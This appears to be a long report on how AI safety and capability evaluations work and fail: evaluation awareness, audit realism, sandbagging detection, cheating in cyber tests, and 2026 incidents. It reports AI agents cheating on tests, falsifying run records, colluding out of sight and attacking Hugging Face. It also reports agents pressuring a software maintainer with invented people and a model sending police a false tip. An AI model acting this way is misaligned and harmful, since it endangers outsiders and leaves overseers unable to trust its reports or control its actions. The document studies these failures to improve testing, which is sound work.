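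*Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, by Montoya, Haskins and Adams, shows that a model can behave differently in a test even when it never mentions the test. The researchers trained coding models to use type hints, which are optional labels in program code, more often in tests than in real use. They then suppressed every detected remark about testing in the models' reasoning. One model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in tests than in real use, and a smaller model used them 65.3 points more often. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the result does not show how common such unmentioned differences are.

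A remark about a test in a model's written reasoning is therefore a fairly good sign that the model recognised the test, but the absence of a remark shows little. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence of what leading models are doing.

Besides reading a model's written reasoning, Anthropic uses a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. In one audit, an early version of Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. It handled this well and kept directing the user towards a therapist and other people. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the tool described the model as treating it as a graded exercise. Such descriptions can be wrong, and according to Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research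 on the internal workings of language models, nobody can check them against what the model believes. Researchers can only check whether the descriptions change as expected, for instance whether they mention tests less often when the scenario becomes more realistic.

### Changing the internal sense of a test

Researchers can measure how often models recognise a test by asking them or by counting their remarks about being tested, but neither method shows whether recognition affects behaviour. To find out, researchers strengthen or weaken a model's internal representation of being in a test, keep the scenario the same, and compare its behaviour.

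Anthropic tried this on Mythos 5 in 200 audit scenarios, which it chose partly because they often led to remarks about testing. It built three internal directions. The first contrasted a test with an ordinary conversation, and the second contrasted monitored with unmonitored work. The third came from descriptions of an agent that behaves differently when watched, and contrasted the agent when watched and when unwatched. Anthropic weakly suppressed each direction in turn. As a control, it did the same with five directions unrelated to testing, such as one contrasting a train arriving with a train leaving.

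Suppressing the direction based on watched agents had the clearest effect. The model mentioned testing less often and misbehaved somewhat more. In particular, it was more likely to accept claims of authority it couldn't verify and to bypass human approval. Self-preservation and power-seeking stayed rare. The other two directions had smaller and less consistent effects.

This is some evidence that the audit made Mythos 5 look better than it would in real use, but the control results weaken that evidence. The controls changed misbehaviour by a comparable or smaller amount, so part of the increase may come from disturbing the model in any way. The directions may also represent more than the model's sense of being tested. For example, Anthropic notes that the contrast between a test and a conversation may affect how friendly the model is.

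In many of the transcripts with the largest changes, the model's reasoning identified a problem, but the model went ahead anyway or left the problem out of its answer. Anthropic suggests that awareness of a test may do more to make the model act on a problem than to make it notice one. If so, a test of whether a model can spot a risky request would carry over to real use better than a test of whether it stops.

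*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that strengthened or suppressed the sense of being tested in the open-weight model Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Strengthening it cut the model's measured rate of self-preservation from 56.7% to 39.9%, while suppressing it left the rate almost unchanged. The 56.7% rate, measured without either intervention, was therefore probably not distorted much, perhaps because the model seldom suspected it was being tested.

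The drop of almost 17 points matters for comparisons over time, though, because a newer model that recognised the same test more often could score better without behaving any differently when it thinks a situation is real. Bharadwaj describes research by the company Goodfire and the AI Security Institute which found that newer open-weight models mentioned testing more often, and that this inflated their measured safety. Anthropic's models may be changing in the same way, since Anthropic reported significantly more remarks about testing from Claude Sonnet 5 than from earlier models.

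### Making a coding audit look real

Another approach is to make tests harder to recognise. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its scenarios and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for correction. These changes cut Claude models' remarks about being tested by a median of 47.3%. However, the researchers had used those remarks to guide their improvements, and they had no concrete evidence of how much less often the models recognised a test without saying so.

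Kissane and colleagues measured realism without relying on remarks. They paired each audit transcript with a series of real ones and had a judge model decide which of the two was real. The realism win rate is

(pairs in which the judge picks the audit as the real one) / (all pairs)

An audit that fools the judge in 8 of 25 pairs has a realism win rate of 32%. If the judge couldn't tell audits from real use, the rate would be about 50%. Comparing pairs avoids a problem with rating transcripts one at a time. When the researchers tried that, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests.

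The main experiment used five scenarios, with ten audits of each. In every scenario, the user asks a coding assistant to fix a program so that it passes its checks, and tells it not to change the checks. One check is impossible to pass, so the assistant can either report this or cheat. Sonnet 4.5 played the auditor, the assistant and the judge.

The realism win rate was 4.6% when the auditor invented the whole setting. It rose to 32.8%, about one pair in three, when the researchers gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, including code with a real bug in a well-known plotting program.

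The judge's reasoning helps explain the rise. It often described invented projects as "too clean", without the clutter that real software accumulates. It gave this reason much less often with the real material, and it also cited unnatural users and artificial pressure less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated project to keep track of. Codebases less closely related to the scenario worked almost as well.

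Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating did not change significantly in the more realistic audits. This is mildly reassuring, because a model that behaved well only for the testers' benefit should have cheated more in a more convincing setting. But with 50 audits in each group, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. If about half the audits in each group ended in cheating, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, also with a wide margin of error.

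The judge still identified the audit in two out of three pairs. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real, and these audits may not have come close to creating that certainty. The judge's view is also only a stand-in for the assistant's. The judge compared a finished transcript with a real one, while the assistant had to act partway through, with no real transcript for comparison.

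Adding real material didn't always make tests much more realistic. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the realism win rate stayed near zero even with real prompts, tools and code. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the real material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. Giving the auditor real users' messages as examples also didn't help much in chat audits for flattery.

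Souly and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can recognise a test, which help explain this. Environment-driven awareness comes from flaws in the simulation that testers can fix, such as a tool that returns inconsistent results. Task-driven awareness comes from the situation itself. For example, an assistant that discovers a plot to replace it has reason to be suspicious however realistic the details are. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found that how plausible the task was mattered more than how realistic the scenario was.

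### From good behaviour in a test to good behaviour in use

The argument that an AI system will behave well in use because it behaved well in a test has four premises, and each needs its own support.

| Premise | How it could be false | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The test situations are like those in use | An agent tested on debugging goes to work in accounting | Scenarios based on real work; separate tests that nobody trained the model on |
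| Recognising the test made no difference to behaviour | The model asks for approval only when it suspects a test | More realistic tests; experiments on the internal sense of a test |
| The behaviour is stable | The model behaves well in nine runs out of ten, or an update changes it | Repeated runs; reworded scenarios; new tests after each update |
| The judge was right | The judge misses a misleading report | Human checks; several judges; models with planted flaws |

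Realistic material can support the first two premises, but those premises are separate claims. An audit of a debugging task might be impossible to tell from real use and still provide no evidence about how the model behaves on accounting tasks. A test that the model easily recognises can predict real behaviour well if the model acts the same way in tests and in real use.

Training can also make test behaviour a poor guide to real use, even when the model does not recognise the test. If a developer trains a model on cases that resemble a test, the model may learn those cases and little else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports that training older Claude models on such cases improved their score on the test but not their results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over better, reducing the model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional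 dilemmas to about zero. The separate audits exposed the narrow training, but a more realistic test setting would not have, because the effect did not depend on the model noticing the test.

A realistic test makes a model less likely to act differently because it suspects it is being tested, but it doesn't make the model's behaviour more stable or the judge more accurate. It can even make judging harder, since bad behaviour is easier to overlook among routine messages.

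For ordinary work, testers can come fairly close to real use. In Anthropic's audits, Mythos 5 showed the least test awareness when the audits started from real coding sessions, but awareness was still higher than in actual use on two of the three measures. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that awareness in simulated deployments was within 2.6 times the level in real traffic, while traditional tests produced substantially more.

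The hardest cases are the rare, high-stakes situations that testers most want to know about. Anthropic had a model rate its audit scenarios for suspiciousness, and every measure of awareness was higher in the more suspicious ones. A model might be just as suspicious if such a situation really arose, in which case *t* and *u* would be nearly equal and the test would be a fair guide despite the high awareness. But if some real high-stakes situations look ordinary to the model, the test could be badly misleading. Anthropic can't yet tell which is true, because it has no reliable source of real transcripts with comparable stakes.

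## Dangerous capability: what a failed task shows

The harm a jailbreak can cause depends on what the system can do once an attacker gets past its safeguards. In early 2024, AI models completed just over 10% of the AI Security Institute's apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, which need less than a year of experience. By late 2025 they completed half of them, and one model had completed tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. A jailbreak that took the same effort at both times would have given the attacker far more capability in late 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with Critical cybersecurity capability, the highest level in the company's safety framework.

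Developers who argue that a model is safe because it can't do something dangerous therefore depend on whether a failed test really shows inability.

### Questions, simulated attacks and trials with people

The cheapest tests are sets of expert questions. The AI Security Institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique, and kept them private. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By December 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than the experts in biology, which works out to about 61%. These tests measure knowledge, and someone can know how an experiment works without being able to carry it out.

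Simulated cyber attacks test whether a model can apply its knowledge in practice. The institute has 95 narrow tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, at four levels of difficulty. It also runs cyber ranges, imitation networks that an agent must get through in many steps. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulated attacks from start to finish. The institute saw this as a sign that recent gains were not limited to one family of models, since Claude Mythos Preview had already shown a similar jump.

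Neither kind of test measures how much a model helps a person. Researchers measure this with uplift trials, in which one group does a task with AI and another does it without. In one of the institute's trials, people with no scientific background wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of people succeeded with the internet alone, for example, these odds would mean that 54% succeeded with AI, with a range of 41% to 66%.

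However, the trial measured protocol writing. The institute grades protocols on a ten-point scale and has confirmed in a laboratory that some AI-written ones work, but a beginner with a good protocol may still fail to carry it out.

### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR expresses capability as a length of time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the group measures it. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results,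 which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If *h* is eight hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

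When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can work unattended for eight hours. It also does not mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every eight-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

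METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

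METR times professionals who are new to each task, so an eight-hour task is a day's work for a new contractor and might take much less for someone who already knows the project. A tenfold rise in the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks were hardly easier for them than 30-minute tasks. A rise in the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours.

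### Why a capable model might fail

A pupil may fail an exam because he doesn't know the subject, had too little time, wanted a place in the easier class, objected to the exam, or was tested on the wrong topic. Each of these reasons has an equivalent in AI testing.

Elicitation means getting a system to show its full capability in a test. It includes choosing the instructions, the tools and the scaffold around the model, and allowing enough computing power. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that the model achieved that score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, with the standard setup that every developer's model gets, and nearly 100% with a custom adapter. The standard setup allows a fair comparison between models, but it is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve, because an attacker can also build an adapter.

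Better scaffolds can also appear after a model's release. The AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised leading models' average success rate on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, by almost 40%. New models with a basic scaffold did not match the best agents built on the previous generation. The gap had started to close by 2025, but a developer that tests only with a simple scaffold may still underestimate what customers will be able to do with its model a few months later.

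The same is true of computing power. Most tests limit how much an agent may use on a task. In 2026, AISI found that raising the limit changed which tasks agents could solve and how fast the field appeared to be advancing. More attempts also help. A model that succeeds in 5% of runs has a 74% chance of failing all six of METR's runs on a task, but someone who could run it 100 times would almost certainly get at least one success.

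METR tries to deal with this by tuning its setup before the real test. It runs the new model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a scaffold that suits it and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. It then runs the main set and checks whether the model ran out of its allowance of text. Keeping the practice tasks separate prevents the testers from tuning the agent to the tasks they will score it on. This work can't prove that no better setup exists, and the AI Security Institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do at their best.

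Sandbagging is harder to rule out, because a model that deliberately fails can produce the same answers as one that lacks the ability. In December 2025 AISI published an experiment that tested ten ways of detecting it. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify the sandbagging models but could not do so reliably. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed when a sandbagging model convincingly imitated a weaker one.

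Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task worked better, and consistently returned the sandbagging models to full performance. But it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

That ambiguity matters less for a capability test than it would for a test of honesty. A tester who wants to know whether a model can help with a weapon needs its best score, regardless of why it scored low earlier. The method requires permission to train the model and at least one correct solution, which outside testers often lack. Also, people had taught the sandbaggers in the game to underperform, and a model that learned to do so by itself might respond differently to training.

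Refusals lower a model's score in a simpler way. If a model can solve 60% of a set of dangerous tasks but refuses half of them at random, it will score 30%. Testers therefore count refusals separately, or ask the developer for a version that seldom refuses. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the finished model and a version without guardrails. Switching off the filters around a model isn't always enough, because the model itself has been trained to refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.5's objections to safety research, described earlier, would have counted as failures in a test that recorded only whether the model completed the work.

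Finally, the task has to resemble the danger, because a test may be harder than what a criminal needs the model to do. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, models could look up the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to put a whole design together. A biologist could have supplied the missing steps, so the failure was better evidence of what the models could do alone than of how much they could help someone.

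A test can also be too easy. Unlike most real work, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Its November update therefore added tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures are reasonable evidence that AI could not yet take over all of AI research, but they come from only a few kinds of task and, like any other failures, may reflect poor elicitation rather than a lack of ability.

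### Passes that were not earned

An agent can also pass a test by cheating, without having the skill being tested. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, an agent must break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, under rules that specify what it may attack. In July 2026 the institute reported that all five models it had checked sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder gave the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Nobody had prompted them to cheat. Common methods included searching the internet for the solution and probing the testing software for the answer.

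For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI found these attempts by having a language model read each record of an agent's reasoning and actions and flag anything outside the rules. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand. The monitor can still miss some cheating, so the rates are lower limits.

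Asking the agents about their attempts to cheat was not a reliable check, because they did not consistently admit to them and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. The institute also reads the records behind its published capability results by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheat has inflated those results.

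Testers who find cheating must decide how to score it. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, of which 40 succeed honestly, 20 succeed by cheating and 40 fail. Counting the cheats as failures gives a success rate of 40%, discarding them gives 50%, and accepting them gives 60%. Testers usually count cheats as failures, but this probably understates the agent's ability, because an agent that took a shortcut might have managed the task honestly. Discarding the cheats is accurate only if the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on hard tasks.

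The choice made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
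| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR says the company's review changed none of them. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

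### Tests that have worn out

Capability benchmarks can become saturated, as HarmBench did. SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of SWE-bench tasks, was for a time the standard measure of AI programming. In February 2026 OpenAI said that it had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), this was because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

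These faults raise scores when a model has memorized a solution and may lack the skill being tested, and lower them when a model solves the problem in a way the answer key doesn't anticipate. Near the top of the scale, a two-point rise might come from better programming, more memorization or a closer match to what the answer key accepts.

Models are reaching top scores on newer tests just as quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a technology company's blog, the ExploitBench score dropped to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Some of the 100% may therefore have come from flaws that the model had read about. The 39% is a better guide to whether the model can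 break into well-maintained software, but the 100% still matters because many organisations run software with known flaws that they haven't repaired.

METR's older set of tasks had few long ones. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Only five took 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A few weeks later, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributes the wide interval to the shortage of long tasks and adds that, for many of them, the time they take people is a guess. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

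When a model fails a hard test, the developer has some evidence that it lacks the capability being tested. A model that passes every task leaves the developer without that evidence and unsure how far its ability extends beyond the test, which weakens a safety argument more than an imprecise measurement would. Harder tests take time to build, and METR's November tasks are so long that measuring how long people need for them is itself a large project.

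### When the test does the damage

The conditions that make a capability test informative also make it dangerous. Testers switch off safeguards so that refusals don't hide what the agent can do, give it a lot of computing power, and sometimes connect it to the internet because a real attacker would have internet access. In July 2026, two such tests harmed or threatened people outside the organisations running them.

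On 8 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, in which agents have to exploit software flaws to retrieve a flag. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they obtained limited private data there and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems.

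Many of these agents were told to exploit a flaw that could not be exploited, which made their tasks impossible. ExploitGym's developers had not intended this. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Failing an impossible task doesn't show that a model lacks the capability, so the broken tasks spoiled the measurement. They also helped to cause the attack.

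The agents could work out the flags quickly, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not raise the agents' scores. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on agents searching for solutions.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own runs. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. Such falsification is a serious problem for capability testing because testers rely on those records to check whether an agent succeeded honestly.

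The investigation had its own limits. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. There was so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the investigators' report, though they say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted.

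OpenAI had not applied the protections of its public products to the test. It later found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The incident is therefore good evidence of what the model could do without those protections, but poor evidence of how often the public product would do such a thing. The company also estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, but nobody had switched it on for this test. One team had noticed agents leaving messages in late May, but the warning did not reach the people who later handled the problem.

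AISI's incident came later the same month. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges and ran seven models through them 122 times in total. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual traffic leaving the system. The researchers found 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the worst, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

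Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are not a good guide to what would happen elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, and some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had the developers' filters switched off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the information they needed. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone. It had thought this instruction unnecessary with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the decision soon enough.

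Smaller oversights can have similar results. According to Anthropic, the four intrusions it discovered in 2026 all took place in tests built by the same outside partner, and a later search by Claude of 9.2 million records found no others as serious. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces one incident to a made-up company name that the test's designers didn't realise matched a real internet domain.

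Both organisations have since changed how they test. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in every test where it uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company has isolated its test machines more strictly and is training models to report a broken task or stop instead of looking for a way round it. AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access, is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and checks more carefully that each task has a permitted solution.

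Most of these changes should also improve the measurements. A solvable task gives a clearer result than an impossible one, and live monitoring catches cheating as well as attacks. But cutting off the internet can make the measurements less accurate, because an agent that can't download a tool may fail where a real attacker would succeed. Testers can reduce this problem by copying tools and websites into the closed system, as long as they can predict what the agent will need.

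The incident at OpenAI also showed a limitation of the usual capability tests, which score each agent alone. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached some milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some of them gave up their own chance of success to try things out for the rest. Tests in which each agent fails alone can therefore greatly underestimate what the same agents could do as a group.

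### Do safety scores just follow capability?

More capable models are not automatically safer, though they do score higher on some safety benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined each model's results on general capability tests into a single number and compared it with the model's safety scores. Many of the safety scores largely rose with that number. For example, a test of whether a model repeats popular misconceptions will tend to favour models that know more.

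Such a score can still measure something useful, since a voter benefits from a correct registration deadline regardless of why the model got it right. But a developer can't use the improvement as evidence that its safety work succeeded, because a larger model and more data might have produced the same improvement. Ren and colleagues therefore argue for measuring properties that don't improve simply because general ability does.

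Jailbreak resistance seems to be one of these. When the AI Security Institute compared models' capability with their resistance to jailbreaks, it found an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. This is consistent with the large differences between developers in how long a jailbreak takes. R² values from small samples are uncertain, though. With 20 systems, for instance, a value at least that high would occur by chance nearly one time in five if there were no relation, and a moderate relation could easily go undetected.

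The rate of attempted cheating in AISI's cyber tests didn't clearly follow capability either. The institute thinks the rate depends more on how a developer trains its models.

A more capable model could also get a better safety score by hiding its misbehaviour better. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If a later, more capable model showed far fewer such problems, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that finding out whether a model misbehaves less or only hides it better requires much deeper access than outside testers normally get before a release.

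Zhu and colleagues found in 2026 that jailbroken frontier models keep their abilities. Developers therefore can't assume that a successful attacker will get a weaker model than the one they tested with the safeguards off. A jailbreak might in principle damage the ability it unlocks, because a request disguised heavily enough to get past the safeguards may also confuse the model.

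## Evidence from systems in use

Some failures are too rare to show up in a test of ordinary size. If a chatbot fails in one conversation in a million, a developer that tests it on 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure before release (1 − 0.999999^10,000). Ten million real conversations will contain about ten failures. The developer would need about three million test conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million (the rule of three).

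Real use brings requests, documents and websites that no tester thought of, but a failure in use becomes evidence only if someone notices it. If users report one failure in a hundred, there is about a 90% chance that ten failures will produce no reports at all. Failure counts also need to be compared with the number of conversations, since ten failures in 10,000 conversations is a failure rate a thousand times higher than ten in ten million.

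### Undercover tests of live products

In a covert test, the testers choose the requests, but they use the same product as the public, with all its filters and account monitoring, and the company doesn't know about the test. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran one such test on each of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. It published the results in November in *Artificial Intelligence*.

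Investigators from the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) randomly assigned each of four AI platforms to one of two scenarios, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Two platforms got a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and two got an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. The requests triggered safeguards on every platform, but all four produced information that GAO judged feasible for an attack, each in less than 12 hours. GAO had planned to give up on a platform after 24 working hours, according to Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*.

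GAO's investigators could therefore get this kind of help from each of the four products with its safeguards on. If such attempts worked less than 47% of the time, four successes in four tests would happen less than one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 5%). This calculation treats the tests as repetitions of a single experiment, and it applies only to people about as skilled as the investigators.

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. Brinsa notes that GAO could not verify every step, and that it used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out the plan, not that the attack would necessarily succeed.

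It is less clear how much the AI contributed. GAO says the information was not new, but the platforms put it together within hours instead of weeks or months. All four tests used AI, so GAO measured the hours but not the weeks or months. An uplift trial would have given a second team the same job with only a search engine.

Readers also can't use the tests to rank the products, because GAO tested each one once, in one scenario, and withheld which result belonged to which company. All four companies say they have improved their safeguards since. The tests predate the release of Claude Fable 5 in June, so they provide no evidence about the models that people use now.

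OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and told GAO that three fell short of its policies, according to Brinsa. That is a failure rate of 0.9%, yet GAO counted the test as a success for the attacker. Both can be true because an attacker can ignore hundreds of refusals and use the few responses that help. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company described its answers to more than 300 prompts as one-third benign, one-third refusals and one-third redirections to something less harmful. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the investigators had still got what they wanted.

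A covert test can also measure how quickly a company reacts, which a test of the model alone cannot. One company suspended the undercover account, which can stop an attacker from coming back, but it did so after the test had ended and the investigators already had the information. Two others deleted parts of the chat history a day later, and GAO couldn't tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions.

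Testers can use the same approach for ordinary failures, as in the study that put voters' questions to seven AI platforms.

### A false tip to the police

Incident reports describe failures that nobody set out to provoke. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes actions Claude took on real websites. These incidents happened in the company's own tests and internal work, so they are evidence about how models behave on the live internet, but not about how they behave in conversations with customers.

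In some cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server. In others it bypassed a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web-fetching tool. It also submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the intrusions it reported earlier.

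On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it came to a page about an unsolved murder with a Philadelphia police form for tips. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of a suspect. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was instructed not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

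A jailbreak test could not have caught this, because nobody was attacking the model. A capability test would only have confirmed that Haiku 4.5 can fill in a form. The closest match among the earlier tests is the one that limits an agent's authority and records whether it stays within the limits. Because the rule here was vague, testers would need several versions of the task:

- the original instructions and an imitation of the police form
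- the same form, with an explicit ban on submitting anything
- the original instructions and a harmless form, such as a newsletter sign-up

If the model sent a false tip under the original instructions but not under the ban, clearer wording would fix most of the problem. If it filled in the newsletter form but not the police form, it would at least be treating forms that can hurt someone differently. A model that sent false tips despite the ban would be much more worrying.

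A behavioural audit could also have found the problem, but only if someone had written a scenario about forms that other people rely on. Testing on random web pages would probably not have been enough. If one page in 100,000 has a form for reporting crimes, a test on 10,000 random pages has less than a 10% chance of including one. A judge might also have passed the transcript, since the model had been told to invent and perform a task.

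Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police hadn't noticed it because the notification had gone to spam. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". More testing of the model would not have shortened that delay. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It could test the monitoring by planting imitation incidents in its logs and measuring how long it takes to find them, much as AuditBench tests auditors with planted flaws.

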